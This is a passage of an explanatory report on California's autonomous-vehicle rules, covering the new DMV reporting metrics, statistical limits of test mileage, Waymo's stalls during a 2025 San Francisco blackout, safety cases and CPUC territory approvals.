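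Tesla (2026) used that term in a filing to the commission, writing that all its rides had "a safety driver in the driver's seat". The label matters because a company may have to report a safety driver taking over from a failing test vehicle, whereas the same action by a chauffeur counts as ordinary driving.

The DMV said Tesla had held a permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver in California since 2014, according to *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch* (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, 2025). But Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (Reuters, 2026). Its whole record since 2016 consists of 550 miles in 2016 and a demo run in 2019.

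Tesla (2026) made the legal argument for the exemption in its reply comments to the CPUC, citing the state's definition of an autonomous vehicle, which leaves out Level 2 systems. Apple raised a related problem in 2017, warning the DMV that its draft wording could let a company develop a Level 3, 4 or 5 system without a permit, because a supervising safety driver might make the car count as Level 2.

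Tesla's exemption fits if the company is using these cars to sell rides with a driver-assistance product. If it is using them to develop a driverless system, the driving looks much more like testing. Elon Musk has repeatedly promised driverless robotaxis in California, and Tesla says it has run an autonomous service in Austin since June 2025. Those facts are reason to investigate whether Tesla is using these cars to develop a driverless system, but they don't establish that it is.

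Tesla has argued for the lighter rules. According to Electrek, it called extending quarterly reports to Level 2 ride services "burdensome". In its reply comments, it said it would accept separate rules on driver training and on telling passengers about the technology. It also claimed that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with the system engaged. The public has much less data to check that claim against without filings like Waymo's, which include trip locations, miles and stoppages.

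By staying outside the system, Tesla is not accumulating the documented test miles that Reuters describes as critical to getting approval for a driverless service in California. Nor does this give Tesla a favorable disengagement rate, because the company has no rate.

### The companies' objections

The companies with good figures disliked the metric too. When the 2019 results came out in February 2020, Waymo said that disengagements did not "distinguish its performance from others". Vogt had called the report "woefully inadequate" for most uses beyond the DMV's own, and said it was a myth that it showed whether a car was ready for commercial service. Waymo and Cruise had the second- and third-lowest rates among the companies Hawkins listed, leaving aside Tesla's 12.2 miles. Urmson, whose company Aurora had a rate over 100 times higher than Waymo's, also called the metric misguided.

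So these complaints had some merit, but they were also convenient. A year earlier, Waymo (2019) had written that the reports helped the state understand "how well a self-driving car is doing its job". Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The companies could have explained those circumstances in the reports they were already filing.

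Vogt suggested that regulators review large amounts of raw video from the tests, and Urmson wanted agencies to talk regularly with companies. Either would give officials more complete information, but the public would lose a figure that every company had to publish. Smith wanted companies to release detailed summaries of their testing, with context, which none had done by then. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, preferred requiring each system to take a standardized performance evaluation before its maker received a testing permit. Companies would then no longer choose the roads or decide which failures counted.

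## Why did California drop disengagement reports, and what replaced them?

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted regulations that abolished the disengagement report. A year earlier, it had proposed keeping the reports and making them stricter. Companies testing with a safety driver now report system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradations that made the driver take over. Companies testing without a safety driver report immobilizations, in which a car stops and a person has to get it moving. The DMV also collects data on hard braking and miles driven.

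### From a stricter report to none

The California DMV (2025) published the first draft on April 25, 2025. It would have required companies to report every disengagement except those expected during a planned test or at the geographic edge of the operating domain. Companies could not have omitted a takeover because a simulator predicted a harmless outcome, as Waymo had done. The draft also divided disengagements into categories, including one for a car that switched itself out of autonomous mode after detecting its own "anomalous behavior", a broader phrase than the "failure" in the old rule.

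The California DMV received 80 written comments on the whole package of regulations, and 30 people spoke at a hearing in San Francisco that June. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture similar situations, in which the system stops driving. They said disengagements had the weakest link to safety of the three, because safety drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons.

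The April draft required companies to report system failures only for vehicles in commercial deployment. Companies asked the DMV to replace disengagement reports with system failure reports for testing, and the DMV agreed in a revision published on December 3, 2025. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the change would avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". A second revision, in January 2026, kept this change and settled smaller matters such as the due dates for quarterly reports.

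The DMV justified dropping the reports mainly by saying that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also listed the removal among its steps to reduce the burden on companies. The old rule covered only disengagements that followed a failure or that safety required, but the DMV wrongly described it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions".

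Some companies, including Apple until mid-2018, had reported far more than that, so routine takeovers did dominate parts of the data. That was a reason to enforce or clarify the definition, which the April draft had begun to do. A better reason for dropping the metric is that, even if companies had applied the definition perfectly, the metric would have reflected the safety driver's caution as well as the car's driving.

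### The four new measures

Companies submit each report as a spreadsheet through the DMV's web portal, using a template that sets the field names, formats and units. If nothing reportable happened, they have to report that too.

| Measure | What triggers it | Testing permits | Deployment permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | With a safety driver: monthly | Level 3 vehicles: quarterly |
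| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops and needs human intervention to move | Driverless: monthly | Level 4 and 5 vehicles: quarterly |
| Hard braking | The vehicle brakes sharply in autonomous mode on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Both kinds: monthly | No regular report |
| Miles traveled | Any driving on public roads, in autonomous mode for test vehicles | Both kinds: monthly | All: quarterly |

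For each system failure during testing, companies must give the California DMV the date, time and coordinates, precise to about 11 meters. They also choose from a list of causes, which includes software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. Khan and colleagues had asked for a shared list of causes. Companies must describe what happened in language a non-technical person can understand. The DMV can demand further evidence, including camera footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event.

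An immobilization report covers how long the car was stopped, what the company tried before someone drove it, and how it left the lane. The company must disclose whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks. It must also say whether several of its cars got stuck within 50 meters of each other and blocked a lane. This last disclosure would help identify fleet-wide failures, such as the one during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, that a count of individual cars could obscure.

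Braking counts as hard when the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. A car slowing from 40 to 33 mph in just under 0.6 seconds would qualify. The company reports what kind of object made the car brake, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing. No employee has to judge whether the event was important, so companies have less room to interpret this measure than the others.

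Hard braking is still an ambiguous sign of danger. It may mean the car noticed a hazard late, or that it responded well when someone ran into the road. The DMV raised the threshold partly because it worried the public would misread "benign safety maneuvers". It excluded slower roads because unexpected braking is less likely to cause a collision there. That makes sense if the concern is rear-end collisions, but the exclusion removes most of the places where a car might brake for a child. In the same regulations, the DMV restricted driverless trucks on local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, citing the complexity of residential neighborhoods, school zones and urban cores.

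The monthly reports for test vehicles became mandatory 120 days after the regulations took effect, or in late August 2026 if the regulations took effect on adoption. At most three rounds of system-failure reports had therefore come due by early December, too few to establish a trend.

### Stuck cars in passenger service

The CPUC started collecting better data on stuck cars before the DMV did. Driverless passenger services in California averaged less than 10,000 miles a quarter until late 2022, but drove over two million in the quarter ending in May 2024. As the services grew, their cars blocked traffic, light rail and emergency crews. The companies' quarterly reports to the CPUC included trips and total numbers of collisions and complaints, but no details about cars that had simply stopped.

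The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced the "stoppage event", which occurs when a car operating under a commission permit stops, cannot continue without outside help, and stays stopped for a set time. Advice from a remote assistant counts as outside help.

If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the company reports it individually. It must say whether the car blocked a bike lane, crosswalk, intersection or public transit vehicle, whether a passenger was inside, and, if staff had to go to the car, when they set out and arrived. For stops of 30 seconds or more, the company provides monthly fleet figures, such as the median time to get moving again and the share of cars that someone had to remove. It submits both quarterly. The requirements apply to all companies in the CPUC's deployment program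 and to those in its pilot program that make more than 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

CPUC staff had proposed that companies report every time a car put itself into a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of a crash. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only stops where someone had to retrieve the car in person, arguing that many of the others were not a problem. San Francisco's transport agencies thought a record of every request for remote assistance could be useful. The CPUC's definition falls between these positions. It includes remote help, but its time thresholds exclude brief stops.

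The two agencies can therefore count the same event differently. Suppose a robotaxi waits three minutes beside a half-closed street until a remote assistant gives it a new route. The CPUC counts this as a stoppage event. The DMV may not count it as an immobilization, because that requires "manual intervention", which the DMV describes as a person driving the car, either at the scene or remotely. However, the DMV's reporting requirements also list "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways to clear the lane, so companies might differ on whether to report such a stop to the DMV.

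The CPUC also replaced quarterly totals of collisions, citations and complaints with a record of each incident, including its time and place. This lets its staff look for locations or times of day with repeated incidents. It is less clear how much of this the public will see, because the CPUC put off deciding which of the new deployment data companies could keep confidential.

### When working software makes a bad decision

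A test car could misjudge a cyclist's speed and start to turn across her path even with all its sensors and software working as designed. If the safety driver braked and nobody was hurt, the event still counted as a disengagement under the old rule, because safety required the driver to take control immediately.

Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis". It could plausibly say no, since nothing broke and the car might handle the next hundred cyclists correctly. The DMV has also said it does not want reports of takeovers unless the driver was responding to a system failure.

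The definition can also be read more broadly, because it includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the permitted causes include software issues and the actions of other road users. Listing other road users would be odd if only broken equipment counted. But a cautious company and a self-serving one could still classify the cyclist incident differently, and both could defend their choice from the wording.

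This could affect a large share of the useful data. Wrong predictions and poor planning together accounted for almost half of the disengagements with a known cause that Khan and colleagues studied. Many of these were probably bad decisions by software that was otherwise working. They are also among the most important events for judging whether a car can drive without a human, because nobody will be there to correct such mistakes.

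The cyclist incident would probably not appear in the hard-braking reports either. Those reports cover braking in autonomous mode, and the car leaves that mode when the safety driver brakes to take control. If the street had a 25 mph limit, the event would not have counted even if the car had braked on its own. Without a crash, the incident might appear in the new data only as part of the month's mileage.

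Companies also don't have to report a takeover that happens because the car has left its operating domain, the conditions it was designed for. The DMV's definitions treat this separately from a system failure, and only system failures must be reported. If fog becomes too thick for the system's design and the safety driver takes over, the company doesn't have to report it. But if the fog also degraded the sensors, the takeover could count as a failure. A company that classes such cases as leaving the operating domain will report fewer failures than one that blames the sensors.

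### What companies no longer have to explain

The April draft would have required companies applying for a driverless testing or deployment permit to explain what caused each hard-braking event in their test data and what they had done about the cause. Companies objected to the manual work. The DMV removed the requirement and said it could still investigate any incident through a "Request for Information", a formal demand for details.

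Officials can reasonably ask about only some events when a large fleet may produce many harmless ones. The remaining data on objects, distances and speeds should help them choose which to examine. But they will have to notice a pattern before they can ask about it, whereas the draft would have made the company look for a cause every time. The DMV also dropped a proposed ten-day deadline for answering these requests. Companies must now make a good-faith effort to reply within a "reasonable time", so a slow answer will be harder to penalize.

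The DMV made a similar concession on stranded cars. Applicants for driverless testing no longer have to state how quickly staff would reach a stopped vehicle, where those staff are based or how many there are, after companies said that these details change with their operations. For passenger services, the CPUC's data on actual response times partly fills this gap, and is better evidence than a company's plan.

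Applicants for driverless testing must still fully describe the factors behind each system failure in the previous year. This makes the decision about what counts as a system failure more important, because a company doesn't have to count or explain an event that it classifies as something else.

### Which distortions remain

The DMV kept the April draft's ban on using simulations to filter events and applied it to system failures. If a malfunction makes the driver take over, the company must report the takeover even if its simulator shows that the car would have stopped safely. Under this rule, Apple could not have limited its reports of system failures to "important" events, as it did in 2018. But it could have left out most of its drivers' precautionary takeovers at construction zones without losing useful information.

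Safety drivers should also feel less pressure to delay taking over, because taking over as a precaution when the system is working properly no longer adds to the count. This addresses Philip Koopman's most serious objection to disengagement reports, although a company could still benefit if its drivers sat through a brief malfunction without taking over.

The new rules do less to account for easy routes. System-failure reports include coordinates, so outsiders who obtain them could work out whether a failure happened on a freeway or a city street. But companies still don't have to break down their mileage by road type, which is needed to calculate a failure rate for each.

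The same problem affects hard braking. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 test miles in a month. Company A drives 1,000 of them on roads with limits of 35 mph or more and records five hard-braking events there. Company B drives 8,000 miles on such roads and records 20. A's rate is a quarter of B's if we divide by all miles driven, but twice B's if we divide by miles on the roads where hard braking is counted. The DMV could prevent this mistake by requiring companies to split their mileage by speed limit.

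Comparing software versions will also be difficult. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, permit applications must name the version so that the department can track risks associated with it. Monthly system-failure reports, however, don't have to include the version or the vehicle's identification number. Monthly reports should reveal a sudden change much sooner than annual reports did, but officials may have to ask the company whether a software update caused it.

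The new reports cover commercial driving, which was one of the largest omissions in the old ones. When a company moves from testing to deployment, it keeps reporting its mileage to the DMV and, for driverless cars, its immobilizations. But it then reports quarterly and no longer submits hard-braking data, so officials will know less about near misses just as the cars start to drive more.

Level 2 systems remain outside all four measures, but the DMV gave itself more room to decide whether a system counts as Level 2. It can now use "any relevant information", including media reports and findings by other regulators, and its definition covers vehicles designed with the goal of reaching Level 3 or higher. This could matter if a company presents a future driverless system as driver assistance while developing it on public roads.

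## How much does passing one testing stage prove about the next?

The DMV looks at the new figures when a company applies to move to the next stage. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and can then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Light vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage. That is enough miles to expose faults that occur every few thousand miles, but far too few to estimate how often the cars would kill someone.

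### The stages and their mileage

Before testing on public roads, a company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble each intended operating domain as closely as practicable. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the mileage required before driverless testing, and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the mileage required before deployment. Heavy vehicles are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more.

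| DMV stage | Miles needed first, light vehicles | Miles needed first, heavy vehicles | Matching CPUC permit for carrying passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | None on public roads | None on public roads | Pilot with a driver, free rides |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver | Driverless pilot, free rides |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more, driverless | 500,000 more, driverless | Driverless deployment, paid rides |

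A light vehicle needs 100,000 test miles before it can enter driverless commercial service, and a heavy truck needs a million. Truck companies can drive most of their miles in other states if conditions there are comparable and the companies file the same reports. Vehicles that cannot exceed 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per stage.

Companies must drive these miles "throughout" the operating domain, so a company could not qualify for downtown San Francisco by testing only on freeways. But the rules don't say how many miles it has to drive on each type of road.

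Once a company has a driverless permit, seven kinds of change require a new approval: a different automation level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction (such as one on driving in heavy rain), and a new make or model of vehicle. Each change requires 25,000 test miles for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one. If the company is extending a driverless testing permit, it must drive those miles with a safety driver. For a light vehicle already in commercial service, miles with or without a safety driver count. The mileage rule would therefore allow a company to start selling driverless rides in a new city after testing there only with a safety driver.

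Software updates and fleet growth are not among the seven changes, so a company can replace its driving software, or go from 50 cars to 1,000, without driving any more test miles first.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has four permits because it also lets companies charge fares with a driver in the car. Its 2020 decision required each vehicle in its pilots to have first spent at least 30 days in permitted testing. Driverless deployment involves a more formal review, described in the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026). The company files a request, staff draft a resolution and the commissioners vote on it, as they did for Waymo and Cruise on August 10, 2023. The CPUC's stages add little independent evidence about crashes, because it leaves the evaluation of driving to the DMV.

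### What 50,000 miles can rule out

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of some event, such as a crash, in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e* to the power −*pn*. That falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* miles without the event, a tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

*3/n events per mile.*

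If a car drives 50,000 miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on its event rate is one every 16,700 miles. As Zhao and colleagues explain, this means that a car with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without an event, not that there is a 95% chance that this car's rate is below the limit.

| Miles without an event | Where the figure comes from | Rates ruled out |
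|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One stage, low-speed vehicle | Worse than one per 3,300 miles |
| 25,000 | A change to a light vehicle's permit | Worse than one per 8,300 miles |
| 50,000 | One stage, light vehicle | Worse than one per 16,700 miles |
| 500,000 | One stage, heavy vehicle | Worse than one per 167,000 miles |
| 275 million | Matching human drivers on deaths | Worse than one per 92 million miles |

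The last row comes from a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A rate of 1.2 would give 250 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

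The DMV's 50,000 miles are 1/5,500 of that distance. Even a car a hundred times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 95% chance of driving them without killing anyone.

Kalra and Paddock expected the fleets of 2016 to need tens or hundreds of years to drive far enough. Miles have accumulated much faster than that, but Waymo's 127 million miles by September 2025 included two deaths. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so those miles rule out only rates above roughly five deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's true rate may be far lower, and the count includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. But the calculation helps explain why the argument about deaths was still unsettled after Waymo had driven more than 2,500 times the DMV's minimum.

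The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when engineers keep changing the software or a company moves to busier streets. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop could keep the overall rate fairly steady while the more complicated software changes. A company would have to show that its car has such a backup and that it works. Otherwise, 50,000 miles spread over ten software versions could include only 5,000 miles on the version about to drive without a safety driver.

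### The rule asks for miles, not clean miles

All these bounds assume that nothing goes wrong. The regulations set no maximum number of crashes or system failures for the 50,000 miles. A company reports what happened, and the DMV decides whether the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk".

Regulators have good reasons not to require a clean record. Companies test to find faults, and a company that had to start again after every failure would have a strong incentive to classify failures as something else, much as companies did with disengagements. It might also avoid difficult streets. But without a pass mark, the public cannot tell from the permit whether a car had two or two hundred system failures during testing.

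The application form for driverless testing also makes it easy to calculate the wrong failure rate. Applicants report all the autonomous miles each vehicle has driven before the application, but only the system failures from the previous year. Suppose a company drove 50,000 miles a year for four years and had 20 failures in the fourth year. Dividing all 200,000 miles by those 20 failures gives one failure every 10,000 miles, but the true rate for that year was one every 2,500. The DMV can avoid the mistake by using the monthly mileage reports it now receives.

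### What a short stage can still do

A fault that occurs once every 5,000 miles will appear ten times in 50,000 miles on average, and the chance of missing it entirely is about one in 22,000. Many faults in an immature system are at least that common. For example, a car that misreads one type of temporary lane marking will probably encounter such a marking within a few hundred miles of city driving.

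For rarer faults, a stage helps mainly by limiting how many people they can hurt. A fault that occurs once every million miles has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles of driving by a small test fleet, so the company will probably move on without finding it. In a fleet that drives two million miles a month, the same fault would appear about twice a month. Keeping the fleet small leaves fewer chances for harm while the company looks for the fault by other means, though it doesn't reveal the fault any sooner. This protection ends when the fleet grows, and California's rules let each company decide how fast to grow.

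Each stage also adds evidence for later decisions. A few million miles can be enough for a useful comparison with human drivers on minor collisions, but not on deaths. The DMV could then revisit its judgment, though a deployment permit does not require it to do so at any particular mileage.

### Problems that a safety driver hides

If a test car hesitates at a blocked junction, the safety driver can take the wheel and drive on. Nobody then learns how long the car would have been stuck, whether a remote assistant could have helped, or how long a crew would have taken to reach it. Even a perfect record with a safety driver leaves these questions open.

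Driverless testing is the first stage that can show how well a company's remote operations, its plans for dealing with police and fire crews, and its measures against misuse by passengers work. Accordingly, the regulations require companies to describe these only when they apply for driverless testing or deployment. But a driverless test may involve a few dozen cars, and some problems appear only with many more.

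### San Francisco's power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road, some of them blocking fire trucks and buses. City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, though one car could account for several, according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026).

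Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to continue. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the replies fell behind. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped fairly well at first, but that the requests overloaded the system as the blackout continued into the evening.

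The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Waymo told the CPUC that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Each car acted sensibly in asking for help when it was unsure, but hundreds of them asking at once caused trouble. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

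An invented example shows why a test fleet could miss this. Suppose an assistant takes one minute to answer a request, and in a blackout each car asks for help after every six minutes of driving. A test fleet of 20 cars would make at most a little over three requests a minute, which four assistants could handle. A commercial fleet of 1,000 cars might have 50 assistants, because on an ordinary day the cars rarely need help at the same time. Fifty assistants can answer 50 requests a minute, enough to keep about 300 cars moving. The other 700 would be stopped in the street at any given moment.

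The real delays may have been worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. He speculated that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests might have been inadequate and might have treated each car as independent instead of as part of a fleet.

More ordinary driving would not have revealed the problem, since Waymo already had over 100 million driverless miles. The relevant measure was the number of large blackouts its fleet had been through. Even if the fleet had been through three without trouble, Waymo could have ruled out only failure rates above 63% per blackout, with 95% confidence. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. That was evidence for the checks, but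 smaller outages put much less strain on the assistants.

Waymo responded by sending its whole fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. Under the rules California adopted in April, such an update would not by itself require a new approval. Requiring approval for every update would have delayed a useful repair. But a change that makes cars request help less often could also make them cross when they should have waited, and outsiders have no test results to help them judge that risk.

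Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. The April rules partly do this. Companies must describe how they set the number of available assistants, and since July 2026 they have had to certify that staff answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The rules set no minimum number of assistants per car. A company could test its own staffing, without waiting for another blackout, by simulating one in which every car asks for help at once.

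### The safety case

The new rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. A company describes its safety case when it applies for any of the three DMV permits, renews a testing permit, or makes one of the seven changes.

The argument must cover five areas. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part breaks. Safety of the intended function concerns harm from a system that is working as designed, which the new system-failure reports may miss. The other three areas are cybersecurity, day-to-day operations, and the risks particular to machine learning. The description may include the expected fleet size, and for driverless vehicles it must give the average and longest communication delays between a car and its remote assistant.

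The California DMV does not receive all of a company's evidence. In its reasons for the final rules, the agency explains that a company must describe how its evidence supports the argument, but need not submit material that may be "highly technical and voluminous". The agency prescribes no single safety standard because, it says, none covers all of automated driving, so companies explain which standards and methods they used. It may ask for more information or bring in outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential, but it is not required to do either.

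The best argument for relying on safety cases is that road miles cannot settle how often rare harm occurs, so other evidence is needed. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine that evidence with road miles. An assessor starts with some confidence, based on design checks and simulation, that the cars have met a demanding safety goal. In the method's worst case, cars that missed the goal are only just worse than the acceptable limit, because that shortfall is the hardest to detect from test miles.

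Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe. Under the method's formula, the cars would have to drive about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. The DMV's 50,000 miles would raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to about 90.005%. So almost all the assessor's confidence about deaths at the time of the permit has to come from the safety case.

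The source of the 90% therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues would base it partly on how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound, but self-driving cars have little such history. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 273 million miles, so the method saves almost no driving without strong evidence from elsewhere.

A safety case can also make a company think about problems that a mileage target doesn't measure. A good one for a large robotaxi fleet would cover what happens when a city loses power. But the company writes the argument and chooses what to emphasize. Before the blackout, Waymo could have truthfully written that its confirmation checks had worked in earlier outages. A reviewer would have had to ask how large those outages were and how many cars they involved. The DMV's outside experts might think to ask that, but they would start from the company's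 summary. Companies sign deployment filings under penalty of perjury, which discourages lying but does little to prevent honest overconfidence.

A safety case can also go out of date. The DMV's earlier draft would have required companies to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. Companies objected that it was unclear which changes were "material" and that reporting them all would be a burden, and the DMV dropped the requirement. It now sees the safety case when a company submits an application or when the DMV requests an update.

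This leaves the largest fleets with the fewest scheduled reviews. Testing permits last two years, and companies must describe the safety case again at each renewal, but a deployment permit has no expiry date. A company could run a commercial service for years, replace most of its software and multiply its fleet without sending the DMV a new safety case for that service, as long as it made none of the seven changes that require one and the DMV didn't ask for one.

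The companies' objection to the word "material" was reasonable, especially for software, where changing a few lines can matter more than a major rewrite. But the DMV had already solved a similar problem for speed by requiring approval only for increases of more than 15 mph. It could have required a new safety case whenever a company doubled its fleet or its number of cars per remote assistant, both of which are easy to measure.

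## Who decides where driverless cars may operate, and how is permission withdrawn?

The DMV and the CPUC decide where driverless cars may carry paying passengers in California, and cities can't block their approval. The DMV can also withdraw part of an approval. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state but let them continue on ordinary streets.

### How Waymo's map grew

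In August 2023, Waymo first won approval to sell driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It has extended the area three times since, and the CPUC's latest approval lists the dates.

| Area added | DMV approval | Request to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from request to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, part of San Mateo County | Before the request | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
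| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The last extension was by far the largest. Before it, Waymo could operate on the Peninsula, in San José and in an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Its territory now also includes the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

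The CPUC's commissioners voted on the first request. Staff decided the other three, because the commission lets them approve changes within what it has already authorized. Opponents of the 2024 extension asked the commissioners to review the staff's approval, and the commissioners upheld it that June.

For the 2026 extension, Waymo filed a map, a description of its operating domain and an updated passenger safety plan. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes a domain that includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all hours and all speed limits. The domain covers all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Only the geographic area had changed since the DMV's approval of March 2025. The DMV had therefore approved freeways by March 2025, about eight months before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

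The approved domain is an outer limit, and Waymo decides how much of it to use. The company says it may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. It also says it validates its technology in each new area before driving there without a human. The public can look up where Waymo has permission to drive, but this permission doesn't show where its cars are driving on a given day.

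The CPUC received 29 responses supporting the request, from organizations for blind people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, bicycle groups, chambers of commerce and others. Many supporters expected fewer crashes or better access to transport. The two protests came from San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee. Besides raising the worries about stalled cars described earlier, they argued that robotaxis would take work from taxi drivers, whose industry has to follow local rules.

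Under the commission's procedure, a protester can argue that the company failed to give proper notice, made a material error in its data, or asked for something the law does not allow. A policy objection does not count if the request follows rules the commission has already set. Waymo pointed out that neither protester had claimed its safety plan was incomplete. Staff checked whether the plan covered the required topics, found that it did, and approved it.

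Such a narrow test helps companies that follow the rules predict the outcome, which they could not do if every extension reopened the question of whether California should have robotaxis at all. But dividing the decision between two agencies let the evidence get out of date. The DMV approved driving in the larger area in November 2025. Waymo's cars later drove into closed freeway work zones, and the company recalled its software, before the CPUC approved paid rides in the larger area in August. The CPUC staff's test did not cover those events because they concerned road safety, so the August approval relied on a DMV decision made before they happened.

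### What local authorities can do

Two San Francisco transport agencies, the SFMTA and the County Transportation Authority, first tried to use environmental law to get the CPUC to reconsider its decision to allow paid rides. California requires an environmental review when an agency uses its discretion to approve something that could foreseeably change the physical environment. In their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046* (2020), the two agencies argued that robotaxis could do this by adding traffic, including empty cars, and increasing emissions. They also expected effects on public transit and emergency access.

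The CPUC had already said that neither the facts nor the law called for such a review. The agencies suggested instead calling the approval a temporary phase for gathering information, and completing the review before any later phase. They said this need not delay any permits. The CPUC modified its decision in 2021, but paid service went ahead.

San Francisco also objected to the August 2023 approval because stalled cars had blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. It sued the commission and lost in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025). A city that wants a service restricted must therefore persuade the state agencies or the legislature.

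A regulator needs evidence to withdraw permission, and the company often holds it. In January 2026, a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) asked Waymo's lawyer about the previous month's power cut in San Francisco. The lawyer said that even the number of cars that had stopped was confidential. Waymo had given preliminary information to the DMV and the commission's staff, but would not discuss it in a public hearing. The information came out after the hearing, when city officials cited company data on the stops.

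Since July 2026, local emergency officials in California have been able to directly order driverless cars to stay out of an area temporarily. A company must move its cars out of the area and keep its other cars from entering until the incident is over. The California DMV says it can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the order.

This should work well when the cars are driving normally and only need to go somewhere else. It would have helped less in the power cut, because a car that has stopped to wait for a remote assistant may not be able to leave when told to. A no-go zone could at least have kept more cars from joining the ones already stuck.

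Airports have the strongest local power, since they can refuse a service altogether. In September 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission proposed publishing each airport's written permission on its website and requiring companies that run driverless services to address airport-specific risks in their passenger safety plans.

An airport can use its veto to negotiate conditions, which is what many cities would like to do. But a company refused by an airport loses only the trips that start or end there, while a company refused by a city in the middle of a metropolitan area could also lose trips between the cities around it. The CPUC's objection to a municipal veto is therefore stronger for city streets than for airports. The objection is weaker against a smaller role for cities, such as a right to have the DMV respond to their evidence about blocked fire stations or bus routes before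 it approves a larger area.

### How Waymo lost access to freeways

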